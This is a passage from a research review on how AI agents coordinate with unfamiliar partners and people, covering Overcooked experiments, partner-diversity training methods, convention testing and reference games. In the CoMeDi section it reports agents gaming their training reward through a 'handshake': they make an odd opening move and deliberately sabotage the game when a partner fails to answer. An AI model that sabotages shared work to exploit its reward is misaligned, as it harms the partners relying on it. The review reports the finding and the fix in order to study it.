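Jha and colleagues also tried adding E3T's partly random partners to their changing kitchens. Cross-play in the standard kitchens fell from 130.51 to 28.21, which they attributed to noisier training that probably needed larger networks and more time. In November 2026, Zhang, Liang and colleagues, in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found a combination that worked. Write S(π, ρ, m) for the average score of agent π with partner ρ in kitchen m. The three approaches then differ in what they average over:

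| Approach | What training maximises |
|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | the average of S(π, ρ, m) over many partners ρ, in one kitchen m |
| Cross-environment cooperation | the average of S(π, π, m) over many kitchens m |
| Combined method | the average of S(π, ρ, m) over many partners ρ and many kitchens m |

Zhang and colleagues first trained self-play agents across changing kitchens and saved early, middle and late versions of each. They then froze six of these agents, with all their versions, and trained a new agent to cooperate with them, again across changing kitchens. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the game, and to do that well it had to learn what its partner was likely to do. Removing the prediction task lowered cross-play scores.

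A simple foraging game showed why partner variety was still necessary. Two agents earned points only when both stood on the same one of two goals, much as in the lever game. Agents trained only on changing layouts coped with new goal positions, but when their partners were also new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with the combined method. Conventions also persisted in the cooking game. At one spot in the ring, some self-play agents set off clockwise and others counterclockwise, even though all had trained across many kitchens.

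The combined method's agents adjusted to their partner's skill. In one situation in the ring, an agent held an onion while one pot needed one more and another needed two. With a skilled partner, it usually put the onion in the emptier pot, which was nearer, as if expecting the partner to add the last one. With a weaker partner, it tended to complete the fuller pot. It also predicted people's movements better than chance, and more accurately in higher-scoring games, perhaps because skilled people are easier to predict.

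In the human trial, 73 people were assigned to either the ring or Counter Circuit, where each played one game with each of six agents. The combined method scored significantly higher than the other five, including fictitious co-play and cross-environment cooperation. In ratings given after each game, people found the combined method's agents more adaptive, less obstructive and less frustrating than the others. They also rated how consistently each agent acted, but Zhang and colleagues claim no comparable advantage there.

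### Making competent partners take a different route

Novice partners are varied, but many of them are simply bad at cooking. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, wanted partners who could do the job but went about it differently. Their method repeats these steps throughout training:

1. Pick one or more states of the game that have come up during training, such as a cook standing at a particular corner.
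2. Train a partner that loses points for getting close to those states, so that it learns another way to do the job.
3. Train the main agent half the time with copies of itself and half the time with such partners. The main agent earns the normal score and doesn't know which states its partner is avoiding.

The partner's reward at each step is the normal reward minus α Σ 1/(d + ε), where d is the distance to a blocked state, α sets the size of the penalty and ε prevents division by zero. Blocking an essential state, such as the one where a cook picks up a dish, would make the partner useless, so the program gradually learns not to block states when doing so greatly lowers the score.

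Kang and colleagues first tested the method on four agents that start in the middle of a grid and must each reach a different goal. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the goals. State-blocking agents scored 957 with separately trained partners, compared with 236 for fictitious co-play and 77 for ordinary self-play, although all three scored over 980 with their own copies. The cross-play scores in Overcooked were:

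| Kitchen | Self-play | Fictitious co-play | Cross-environment cooperation | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 219 | 256 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 499 | 479 | 251 | 493 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 175 | 316 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 81 | 160 |
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 52 | 168 |

The comparison somewhat favours state blocking, because the researchers tuned its settings for each kitchen, while a single cross-environment agent had to handle them all. Fictitious co-play also beat cross-environment cooperation in four of the five kitchens in this comparison, whereas Jha and colleagues had found that cross-environment cooperation did better on average. The rankings evidently depend on how a team implements the methods.

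State blocking also did best with people. Each of 40 participants played 35 one-minute games, covering seven methods in all five kitchens. State-blocking agents had the highest scores in every kitchen, the best ratings for coordination and the fewest collisions (moves blocked by the other cook) per delivery. However, measuring collisions per delivery favors agents that deliver more. Games with state-blocking agents averaged 2.9 deliveries, compared with 1.2 for self-play, so with the same number of collisions per game, their rate would be less than half that of self-play agents.

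Pairs with similar scores in these games could differ in how much they worked together. Games with E3T agents averaged 2.6 deliveries, nearly as many as games with state blocking. But a cook received something the other had passed only 0.7 times per game on average, compared with 2.2 times with state blocking.

### High scores from cooks who work separately

*Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) argues that a team can earn a high score even if its two cooks ignore each other or a person makes up for an unhelpful agent. The paper therefore measures interdependence, which occurs when one cook's action creates a condition that the other's later action requires, such as when one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. Formally, one cook's action a and the other's later action b are interdependent if add(a) ⊆ pre(b), where add(a) is the set of facts that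 a makes true and pre(b) is the set that must be true before b can happen.

Interdependence is constructive if it also meets two conditions:

1. The object ends up contributing to the goal, as an onion does when it becomes part of a delivered soup.
2. The object doesn't go in a circle. The giver never gets it back in the same state, and the receiver did not have it in that state before.

The researchers tested fictitious co-play and three related methods, COLE, MEP and HSP, all of which train an agent with a varied pool of partners. In the final study, 31 people played with these agents in Counter Circuit, where players can choose whether to pass items, and Forced Coordination, where they must. The researchers counted an offer as ignored if a person put something on the counter and the agent did not take it.

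| Agent | Circuit: score | Circuit: constructive handovers | Circuit: offers ignored | Forced: score | Forced: constructive handovers | Forced: offers ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
| Fictitious co-play | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

Scores rose with constructive interdependence in Forced Coordination (r = 0.81) but hardly at all in Counter Circuit (r = 0.19). The Forced Coordination correlation is largely a result of the kitchen's layout. Every soup there needs three onions and a dish from across the divider, and the averages come to almost exactly four handovers per delivery. The Counter Circuit result is more informative. The highest-scoring agents there, trained with COLE, made only about one constructive handover for every two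 soups.

The researchers' test with a scripted partner is stronger evidence of rigidity, because working separately is fine if it suits both cooks, and people may put an onion down just to free their hands. The scripted partner kept placing onions on the counter for the agent to collect. The agents ignored 76% to 100% of them, and those trained with HSP and fictitious co-play scored zero. Training with varied partners had not taught them to respond to this one, probably because self-play partners rarely learn to pass items if they can do the task alone.

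As a remedy, Biswas and colleagues added 0.3 points to the training reward for each point of constructive interdependence. Agents then made more useful handovers during training and scored about as well as before, but the researchers have not reported how these agents play with people. They also did not test cross-environment cooperation, the combined method or state blocking.

### How far visible kitchens test conventions

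An agent may fail with a stranger because their conventions clash, or because the stranger leads it into situations it has never seen. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a variant of Cat & Dog. Alice sees the animal and can press any of several buttons to light a numbered bulb. Whichever button she presses, the bulb's number is odd for one animal and even for the other, so Bob can identify the animal without a convention. But self-play agents learned to use only a few buttons and failed when a new partner pressed others.

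To see which problem mattered in Overcooked, the researchers trained ten agents in each kitchen and collected situations from games between them. They then trained agents in self-play, starting each game from one of these situations. Each agent trained only with itself, so different agents had no chance to agree on a convention.

| Kitchen | Ordinary training: with itself | Ordinary training: with others | Varied starts: with itself | Varied starts: with others |
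|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two kitchens caused no difficulty to begin with, and varied starts nearly solved the problem in a third kitchen. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked mainly tests whether agents can handle unfamiliar situations. This fits both the large benefit of novice partners in fictitious co-play and the explanation that Carroll and colleagues thought unlikely. The conclusion is less secure for the ring, where a gap of 71 points remained. Choosing a direction there is a coordination problem, and agents can still choose incompatible directions after seeing many situations.

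Full visibility limits how much conventions can matter. When both cooks see everything, each can work out a good plan from the current position without interpreting the other's earlier moves. They fail only if their plans clash, as when two people meeting in a corridor step to the same side. They don't need a code like those in Hanabi, because neither knows anything the other doesn't.

Overcooked V2 creates that need by showing the recipe to only one cook. In two of its six kitchens, that cook can press a button that reveals the recipe to the other, for a penalty. In two more, the cooks learn only whether a delivery was correct, so they have to develop a code as they play. In the last two, the informed cook can show the recipe by putting the right ingredient in the pot.

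Self-play agents invented codes, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter, that unfamiliar partners did not understand. They scored well over 100 when paired with themselves, but their cross-play scores ranged from −81 to 40. Varied starts helped most in the smaller of the two kitchens with demonstrations, where cross-play rose from 36 to 112, but cross-play scores stayed below zero in all four kitchens without demonstrations. Fictitious co-play averaged between 1 and 46 across the six kitchens, possibly because the partner population was small. Chirra and colleagues' programs, which language models wrote, did far better in these kitchens, without training against a population of partners.

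## A fixed route in the Overcooked ring kitchen

*Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which people did slightly better in the ring kitchen with an agent that kept walking counterclockwise than with one that varied its route. They also rated the counterclockwise agent slightly higher. It had been trained with varied partners, which researchers do to make agents flexible. Li, Zhang and colleagues had developed the agent that varied its route.

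The agent with the fixed route came from maximum-entropy population training (MEP), which has two stages:

1. Train a small population of partners, five in this case, with a bonus for variety in what the population does.
2. Train the final agent with these partners, more often with the ones it finds hard to work with.

The flexible agent, COLE (cooperative open-ended learning), trained with a population that kept growing. Its training repeats three steps for 60 to 80 generations:

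1. Measure how well each pair in the population scores together.
2. Give each member a weight, which is larger the less it contributes to cooperation. The contribution is a Shapley value, the average amount a member adds to a group's total over all the orders in which the members could join.
3. Train a new version of the agent, a quarter of the time with itself and the rest with partners drawn according to these weights. Then add it to the population, which holds up to 50.

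### Scores and ratings

The trial had 130 students, 70 of whom had never played Overcooked. In each of the five standard kitchens, each student played a one-minute game with COLE and another with a second agent, which was the same in every kitchen. The researchers picked each student's second agent at random from MEP, fictitious co-play, self-play and an agent from a population that had trained together, so only about 32 students would have played with MEP. Students could tell their two partners apart only by the colour of their hats. After each game they rated from 1 to 7 how good the teamwork was, how much the agent contributed and how well they understood its intentions.

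In the ring, MEP came first and COLE a close second. Li and colleagues describe the difference as marginal and report no test of whether it could be due to chance. COLE had the best scores and ratings in Asymmetric Advantages, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. In Cramped Room, the methods performed similarly except for self-play, which did worse.

At the end, people compared their two partners. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference and 1 is the strongest preference for COLE, those who had played with MEP averaged 0.60 for which agent cooperated more fluently, 0.68 for which they preferred and 0.61 for which they understood better. The fixed route may have helped in one kitchen, but on average people still preferred COLE overall and thought they understood it better.

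MEP lost its advantage in the ring when its partners were artificial. With a human proxy, COLE scored higher than MEP, averaging 129 points. When the researchers paired the five types of agent with one another, MEP had the lowest average, at 125, and COLE the highest, at 166. Li and colleagues say that MEP does worse with partners who lack human-level intelligence. But those trained agents were competent cooks, so it is more likely that some of them couldn't change their own route to suit MEP's.

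### What the researchers saw and what they inferred

After watching recordings of the games, Li and colleagues concluded that people did well with MEP because they could easily adapt to its route. COLE changed its route with the situation, which led to more conflicts. The paper doesn't make clear which way people walked. Both the paper and the project page, *Cooperative Open-ended Learning Framework for Zero-shot Coordination*, say that people chose "the opposite direction". Literally, that means clockwise, but then the cooks would have kept running into each other. The researchers may have meant that people kept to the opposite side of the ring, or turned round when they met the agent.

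The trial measured scores and ratings, but not how consistent each agent's route was, how often people changed their own routes, or whether they could predict where the agent would go next. The researchers also did not vary the route on its own. MEP and COLE differed throughout their training, and any of those differences could have affected the result. A direct test would pair people with the same agent twice, once with a fixed route and once with the agent free to change it.

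The researchers also argue that MEP's predictability led people to overrate its contribution. That seems too harsh, because a steady route is a contribution if it lets a person plan around the agent and the pair delivers more soup.

### Who should turn round?

A small calculation shows why the same habit could help with people and hurt with other agents. Suppose two cooks have just met face to face in the ring. If exactly one turns round, they walk the same way and the problem is solved. If neither turns, they stay blocked, and if both turn, they meet again on the far side. Let *p* be the probability that the partner turns and *q* the probability that the agent does. The chance of solving the problem is

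p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q(1 − 2p)

When *p* is above one half, any increase in *q* makes things worse, so the agent should never turn. When *p* is below one half, the agent should always turn. With invented values for two kinds of partner, the chances are:

| | Agent never turns | Agent turns half the time | Agent always turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Partner turns 80% of the time** | 80% | 50% | 20% |
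| **Partner turns 10% of the time** | 10% | 50% | 90% |

A fixed agent is therefore the better partner for a player that usually gives way. This is the second step in the argument for predictability, that the partner must be able to act on what it expects. A person who sees the agent coming can turn round, but a program that has only learned to walk clockwise can't, even if it predicts the collision.

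Li and colleagues recorded a game in which neither partner gave way. They had trained one player, a version of COLE, only with partners that cooperated badly and never with itself. It was going for a plate while its partner, already holding one, was trying to reach the pot. They blocked each other for about 11 seconds and took another 7 to resolve the conflict, using up about 18 seconds of a one-minute game.

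The calculation covers only whether the cooks get past each other. With an agent that follows a fixed route, the person makes every detour, and the score doesn't include that effort either.

### Knowing an agent's habits and choosing them

People might like a partner with regular habits because they know what it will do, or because they can arrange the work to suit themselves. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, separated these explanations by training an Overcooked agent with adjustable settings. In each training game, the agent received random weights for putting onions in the pot, putting soup in a dish and delivering it. A positive weight gave the agent extra reward for doing that job itself, and a negative weight reduced its reward. So a single agent learned many ways to divide the work, and a person could later choose among them by setting a job to "encourage",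 "neutral" or "discourage".

With the settings hidden and neutral, 59 people scored higher with this agent than with a self-play agent in every kitchen except Forced Coordination. In the main experiment, 116 people each played in two kitchens. In each kitchen they played three rounds with settings they chose, three with random settings they could see but not change, and three with random settings they couldn't see. After every round, they rated their partner on a 21-step scale. The table gives the difference from hidden settings, after adjusting for the score, the kitchen and the settings themselves:

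| | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings visible but fixed | +1.76 | +0.39 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |
| Settings visible and chosen by the person | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |

Seeing the settings made the agent seem more predictable, but not significantly more effective or enjoyable. Choosing the settings did raise its ratings for effectiveness and enjoyment, each by slightly more than one extra delivered dish did. McDonald and Gonzalez also compared only the two conditions with visible settings, adjusting for how well the agent seemed to follow them. In that comparison, choosing the settings made no difference to how predictable the agent seemed, but still made it seem more effective and enjoyable. This is stronger evidence than the ring result because all three conditions used the same trained agent. It implies that people value having a say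 in what their partner does, beyond being able to predict it.

People also expected the agent to follow its settings, and they gave higher ratings on all three questions when they thought it had. The difference in the effectiveness and enjoyment ratings was larger when people had chosen the settings themselves.

Before a final round in each kitchen, people picked which kind of partner they wanted, and most picked the controllable one. In the ring, Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, they tended to choose settings that encouraged one job and discouraged the other, although other settings scored as well or better on average. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as a sign that people will give up points for predictability. But after only three rounds of trying out settings, many people probably didn't know which scored best. They may also have wanted a clear division of labour, with the agent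 filling the pots while they made the deliveries, which would be a convention agreed before the game.

### The effort of adapting

People can find it hard to adapt even when they can do it. In *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming*, Bhambri, Verma and colleagues (2023) had 20 people make and deliver soup with a helper agent in two versions of a simplified Overcooked. In the flexible version, people chose their own actions and had to adapt to the helper's. In the rigid version, they followed a set plan, with the next action highlighted in red, and knew that the helper had a fixed plan too.

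Everyone finished the task in the rigid version, and people spent an average of 52 seconds on it, compared with 82 in the flexible version (p = 0.03). In the flexible version, the helper offered a bowl at a passing station. Only two of the six people who took it completed the task, while all ten who fetched a bowl from the dispenser themselves finished. The paper does not report what happened to the other four.

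People also found the flexible version somewhat more demanding. They rated which version took more mental effort on a scale from 1 (the flexible one) to 7 (the rigid one), with 4 meaning no difference, and their average was 3.1. On a scale from 1 to 5, their frustration with deciding what to do next averaged 2.75 in the flexible version and 2.2 in the rigid one.

These results don't isolate the effort of adapting to a partner. The rigid version fixed the helper's behaviour, but it also gave people a working plan and pointed out each step, which would save time with any partner. If everyone played the flexible version first, as the paper's description suggests, practice would also have helped them in the rigid one. Still, the study deals with the effort of adapting, which people in the ring trial weren't asked about. They may have enjoyed MEP's steady route because going round a loop in the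 right direction takes little thought. An agent with an equally fixed but more complicated habit would leave its partner with more to work out, and some people would do better to ignore it, as ten did in this study.

### When both partners wait

Flexibility on both sides causes its own trouble. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, studied it in a divided kitchen where two cooks can make any of three salads. Each salad needs one ingredient from each side, so the cooks have to settle on the same one without talking, and they have 40 steps to deliver it. The researchers' nested training works in three stages:

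1. Write simple programs by hand, each of which always makes the same salad.
2. Train agents with these programs. An agent has to find out which salad its partner is making, so it learns to wait and then follow.
3. Freeze a group of these followers and train a new agent with them.

In the second stage, agents committed to a salad after their partner in 85.5% of games. In the third stage, waiting no longer worked because the partner was waiting too. The new agent learned to commit first and did so in 79.6% of games with followers it had not met. When it led, the follower's first ingredient belonged to the same salad 84% of the time.

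The researchers repeated this with six agent designs, which differed mainly in how they kept track of their partner:

| Pair | Games ending in a delivered salad |
|---|---|
| A fixed program and an agent trained to follow it | about 95% |
| Two agents that had both trained only with fixed programs | 35% to 63% |
| A follower and an agent trained to work with followers | 68% to 92% |

The most rigid partner had the best results, although its followers had an advantage because they had trained with those same programs. Two followers paired together did much worse, like the two driverless taxis that each tried to give way. So when one partner already adapts well, the other can help most by sticking to one course of action.

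The agent can lead without a fixed habit. Its partner may not know in advance which salad it will choose, but the agent usually picks up its first ingredient by the fourth step, and the partner can see this and respond. In the terms used for robot arms, the agent's behaviour is legible early even if it isn't predictable beforehand. A fixed route in the ring kitchen has a similar effect once a person has seen the agent walk a few squares.

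Freezing the partners also keeps private codes from forming, since a learner can't develop a code with a partner that never changes. Biswas and colleagues proved this under two assumptions: the hand-written programs contain no private codes, and a single policy can work perfectly with every training partner. When they let two agents learn together, the agents always succeeded with their training partners but only 18.75% of the time with other partners. For agents from nested training, success fell by only 5 to 28 percentage points.

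In a trial with 25 people, the nested agent delivered a salad in 79.6% of games and PACE did so in 52.0%. PACE also adapts, but it had trained only with fixed programs. People felt less rushed with the nested agent and rated it more adaptive (4.4 against 2.6), even though it had learned to lead. It also improved over five games with the same person, while PACE stayed about level. The trial didn't include an agent that always makes the same salad, so it doesn't show whether people need a partner that adapts or just one that decides early.

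Such an agent would fail with anyone who couldn't make that salad. Biswas and colleagues tested this problem in a larger kitchen with six salads, where each partner could make only two and the agent didn't know which. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 succeeded in 33% of these games, compared with 89% when its partner could follow any choice. An agent trained with such partners succeeded in 77%. It would pick up an ingredient and hold it while watching its partner. The partner typically responded after 12 steps if it could use that ingredient and after 29 if it couldn't. GPT-6.1 worked out its partners' limits more slowly, and its success rate rose from 16% in the first game with a partner to 46% in the fifth.

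## ConventionPlay: leading, following and testing a partner

All the salads in the nested-training experiments were worth the same, so any salad would do as long as both cooks could make it. Often one convention is worth more than another. Suppose two cooks can either pass onions across a counter or carry them around it. The pair earns 3 points a round if both pass and 2 if both carry. If one passes while the other carries, the onions pile up on the counter and the pair earns nothing.

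| | Partner passes | Partner carries |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent passes** | 3 | 0 |
| **Agent carries** | 0 | 2 |

The agent finds its partner carrying, with 20 rounds left. Some partners can only carry, while others copy whatever the agent did in the previous round. The agent doesn't know which kind it has met. Three simple plans would earn the following totals:

| Agent's plan | Partner can only carry | Partner copies the agent |
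|---|---|---|
| Always carry | 40 | 40 |
| Always pass | 0 | 57 |
| Pass twice, then do what the partner is doing | 36 | 57 |

An agent that always follows leaves the pair at the worse convention even when its partner could have changed, while an agent that always insists scores nothing with a partner who can't change. Testing the partner for two rounds loses 4 points if the partner can only carry and gains 17 if the partner copies.

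### Training partners with limited repertoires

Agents trained with varied partners usually learn to follow, because each of their training partners sticks to its own way of playing. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, added training partners that can change, but only within limits. The method has four steps:

1. Train 30 or 40 agents in self-play from different random starting points. Each settles on one convention and keeps to it.
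2. Pair these agents with one another and group those that score well and badly with the same partners. Each group counts as one convention.
3. Train a set of followers. Each has a limited repertoire of at least two conventions but never all of them, and learns a best response to agents from those groups only.
4. Train the final agent with the fixed agents and the followers together. It remembers the game so far, but nobody tells it which kind of partner it has met or what that partner can do.

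The final agent is rewarded only for the shared score, with no bonus for testing or influencing its partner. Testing still helps because partners differ. An agent that always follows misses the chance to lead partners who would follow it, and one that insists on the best convention fails with any partner who doesn't know it. In an earlier version of the paper, Sriraman and colleagues compared the situation to two strangers who each speak several languages, some better than others, and might try a few before settling on one.

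### What testing gained and what it cost

The researchers used three tasks. In a matching game, two agents choose among eight actions 20 times, and each can see the other's last three choices. In a rendezvous game, they must meet at one of six landmarks. In Task-Relay, they build an object by one of five routes, such as welding or riveting, and one agent should prepare the next tool while the other works. Each task had one version in which all conventions had the same payoff and two in which payoffs differed.

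Sriraman and colleagues report a gain of 10 to 50% with adaptive partners and a loss of up to 5% with fixed ones when payoffs differ. They report parity when payoffs are the same. The next table gives the average share of the best possible score with each partner in the versions where every convention had a different value. The SyKLRBR method trains agents level by level, as off-belief learning does, but without limiting the followers' repertoires.

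| Task | Partners | Fictitious co-play | SyKLRBR | ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game | Fixed | 95% | 93% | 86% |
| Matching game | Followers | 39% | 42% | 81% |
| Rendezvous | Fixed | 87% | 88% | 97% |
| Rendezvous | Followers | 75% | 74% | 91% |
| Task-Relay | Fixed | 53% | 61% | 63% |
| Task-Relay | Followers | 18% | 4% | 67% |

The gains with followers are large, but the loss with fixed partners in the matching game is 9 percentage points, more than the summary suggests. Measured by score, the loss is only 0.8 points (36.6 against 37.4 on a scale of 100). The two measures can differ this much because the partners an agent has most reason to test, those stuck with a low-scoring convention, add little to the total score.

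The loss comes from probing the partner. When the partner always chose the action with the lowest payoff, most other agents matched it within one to three rounds, while ConventionPlay agents took three to six. Each missed round loses a twentieth of the reward available with such a partner. The researchers also tested followers that stopped adapting after a set number of rounds. ConventionPlay had no advantage with followers that stopped early, and its advantage grew the longer they kept adapting.

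When payoffs are equal, ConventionPlay also only roughly matches the other methods. With fixed partners, it scored 1 to 7 points below the best method in each task. With followers in the matching game, still with equal payoffs, it scored 86 points, against 72 for the best alternative. As in the salad kitchen, two followers can get stuck whatever the payoffs. In Task-Relay, such pairs kept making moves that didn't commit them to anything.

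Two agents that both test their partner can also interfere with each other. The October paper doesn't report results for pairs of ConventionPlay agents, but the April version does. In a matching game with unequal payoffs, agents paired with copies of themselves achieved 60% of the possible score, compared with 92% for SyKLRBR. In the rendezvous game, the two methods scored about the same. The training procedure has changed since then, so the newer agents may do better, but in neither version do agents train with partners that also test them.

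### Other ways to prepare for many conventions

ConventionPlay requires a rough estimate of how many conventions there are, and it assumes that a future partner is equally likely to use any of them. Self-play finds some conventions more often than others. Sriraman and colleagues built a matching game in which one convention covered six actions and two others covered one action each, and their self-play agents mostly found the largest. Drawing training partners evenly from each convention raised scores by up to 40%, but the test partners were also spread evenly across conventions. If most real partners used the convention that self-play usually finds, drawing evenly would help less.

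The method also can't teach an agent conventions that its first population never discovered. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, deliberately searched for such conventions. Their method, CoMeDi, trains agents one after another. Each new agent earns points for playing well with itself and loses points for playing well with the earlier agent it plays best with. If two agents take routes through a kitchen that never get in each other's way, they can play well together, so CoMeDi doesn't count their routes as different conventions.

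An agent can exploit this reward by making an odd opening move, such as leaving a plate in a strange place, and sabotaging the game if the partner doesn't give the expected reply. Sarkar and colleagues call this a handshake. It also tests the partner, but to find out whom to fail with. To remove the incentive, they started some training games from positions that a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar partners had reached, and rewarded normal cooperation from there, so an agent could no longer be sure from a missed handshake that its partner was a stranger. In a small balancing game, agents trained without this change stepped off the beam in 16% of games with an earlier agent, while agents trained with it never did.

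Sarkar and colleagues then trained one agent on eight conventions and tested it with 25 people in the ring kitchen. It averaged 3.68 points, compared with 2.48 for the version without protection from handshakes and 2.08 for self-play. A classifier estimated which convention each person was following. Twenty people mostly followed the first convention, which ordinary self-play had found, three mostly followed the eighth, and two mostly followed the third. Nobody kept to a single convention throughout. The method needs no human records, but it needs people's habits to be close to the conventions it generates.

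Designers who know a game's symmetries can create varied training partners more easily. Other-play renames colours or levers to stop private codes from forming. Hammond, Craggs and colleagues (2024) used the same renaming in *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* to produce more of these codes. If a training partner treats a red hint as "play this card", the agent also trains with versions of that partner that use a blue or green hint to mean the same thing.

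Two rounds of the ten-lever game, with 1 point for each match, illustrate the benefit of training with renamed partners. Each ordinary training partner pulls the same lever in both rounds, and that lever is always one of the same five. An ordinary agent guesses among those five in the first round and copies its partner in the second, so it averages 1/5 + 1 = 1.2 points. When partners may pull any of the ten levers, the agent guesses right one time in ten and can copy only the five levers it knows, so its average falls to 1/10 + 1/2 = 0.6. An agent trained with renamed partners averages 1/10 + 1 = 1.1 with both kinds of partner.

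In Hanabi, renaming raised the average score with unfamiliar self-play agents from 13.09 to 15.40 when the agent had six training partners. It lowered scores with off-belief agents in some tests. Hammond and colleagues suggest this happened because their agent had learned to avoid colour hints, which are risky when a colour might mean anything, while off-belief agents depend on them. Renaming can't produce a convention that scores higher or lower than the original, because a symmetry leaves the score unchanged. It prepares an agent for partners who use a different colour, but not for steering a partner from carrying to passing.

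An agent can also learn each partner's habits separately. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, split an agent's network into one part for the task and another for each partner. The probability of an action a in state s with partner i is proportional to

g(a | s) × gᵢ(a | z)

where g is the shared task part, gᵢ is the part for partner i, and z is the task part's summary of the state. Training pushes g towards the average of the best responses to all partners. If only one action makes sense, g settles on it. If several would do, g leaves them open and gᵢ chooses. A new partner then requires a new gᵢ, but the agent doesn't have to relearn the game.

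People seem to keep conventions in a similar way. Shih and colleagues had 23 pairs practise matching choices and then gave them new problems. On their first try, pairs did better when the two good options were the same as before than when both were unfamiliar. The artificial version is more demanding because it needs the identity of its current partner, relies on new partners resembling the training ones, and requires further training with each new partner.

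*CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) avoids that retraining. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on games between 36 partners with different preferences, such as a dislike of fetching dishes, and agents that had learned to suit them. The network uses its last five games with a partner to predict what a well-suited teammate would do next. It averaged 68.8 points with unfamiliar partners in five kitchens, compared with 56.2 for HSP, a method that used the same pool of partners. Most of the improvement came within the first 15 games.

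In a trial in the ring kitchen, 36 people each played eight games in a row with each of four agents. CooT had the highest average score, 63.5 against 53.0 for MEP, and half the participants chose it as the best partner. CooT needs designers to list the kinds of events that partners might care about, and it needs to meet the same partner repeatedly. It also learns by watching, and its training examples come from agents that suited their partners' preferences, so its training does little to encourage it to test whether a partner would accept something better.

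### What a test is like for the partner

An agent that tests its partner deliberately makes itself harder to predict. The cook who has been carrying onions sees the agent put one on the counter and can't tell whether this is a proposal, a mistake or a new habit. If the cook switches roles just as the agent gives up on the test, they fail to coordinate again. A person might also draw the wrong conclusion and stop making an effort, as some people did with the other-play agent in Hanabi. Sriraman and colleagues tested only artificial partners, which don't lose patience, so their results can't show how people would respond to six rounds of testing.

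A test is easier to understand if the action shows what the agent is proposing and the agent can undo it. Holding an ingredient, as the nested-training agent did in the kitchen with six salads, meets both conditions, but even this kind of test takes time. When the partner couldn't make the proposed salad, Biswas and colleagues found that the agent switched to one the partner could make in 61% of games. It delivered a salad in only 21% of the games where it switched and in none of the others.

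### When a short test is worth it

Return to the two cooks, with n rounds left and a probability p that the partner will copy the agent. Testing earns 3(n − 1) points with a partner who copies and 2(n − 2) with one who can only carry, while following earns 2n with either. On average, testing is better when

p > 4/(n + 1)

| Rounds left | Testing pays if the chance that the partner can change is above |
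|---|---|
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 36% |
| 20 | 19% |
| 100 | 4% |

Testing a partner never works better than not testing when there are three rounds or fewer. Two strangers who meet once and choose at the same moment cannot test each other, so the agent should do whatever it expects the partner to do. A single encounter can still allow a test if it contains many small moves, as a game set in a kitchen does.

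In a long relationship, even a small chance of improvement justifies a test, provided the agent remembers the result. But the result can become outdated. Wang and colleagues switched CooT's partner without warning, and CooT needed up to six games to recover. It did worse when given a record of more than five games, probably because the older games no longer described the partner. People in the CoMeDi trial moved between conventions, so an agent working with a person may need to retest occasionally, though each test interrupts a routine the person relies on.

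The table counts only lost points. Suppose the pair also loses the equivalent of 2 points to confusion or extra effort with each mismatch. With 20 rounds left, testing would then be worthwhile only if the partner had at least a 35% chance of being able to change, up from 19%. If that extra loss is 17 points or more, testing isn't worthwhile even with a partner who is certain to copy. Two cars choosing sides on a narrow road are in that position unless they can signal before they are close enough to collide.

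The calculation also assumes that a failed test does no lasting harm. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, proved that no learning method can reliably cooperate with every possible adaptive partner in a repeated game, even if each partner would cooperate with some fixed strategy. For example, one cook might work only with people who pass in the first round, and another only with people who carry, with each refusing to cooperate ever again after the wrong start. Both are easy partners for someone who knows them, but no opening move suits both, and by the time the agent learns which cook it has met, that cook may already have stopped cooperating for good.

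## People and language models naming ambiguous figures

Partners in a kitchen or a lever game choose among a few possible conventions, but two people talking about something that has no name can choose almost any words. To study how people settle on words, psychologists use tangrams, figures all made from the same seven flat pieces. One person may see a dancer in a tangram where another sees a bird.

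In the tangram game, a director describes a target figure and a partner has to pick it out from a set. The same figures come up over several rounds. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, treated describing a figure as joint work. The director proposes a phrase, and the two partners repair, expand or replace it until both accept it, while trying to keep their combined effort low. A long first description such as "someone leaping with one arm in the air" can shrink to "leaping dancer" within a few rounds. Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019), in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, recorded 83 pairs playing online. Each pair's wording became more stable and less like that of other pairs.

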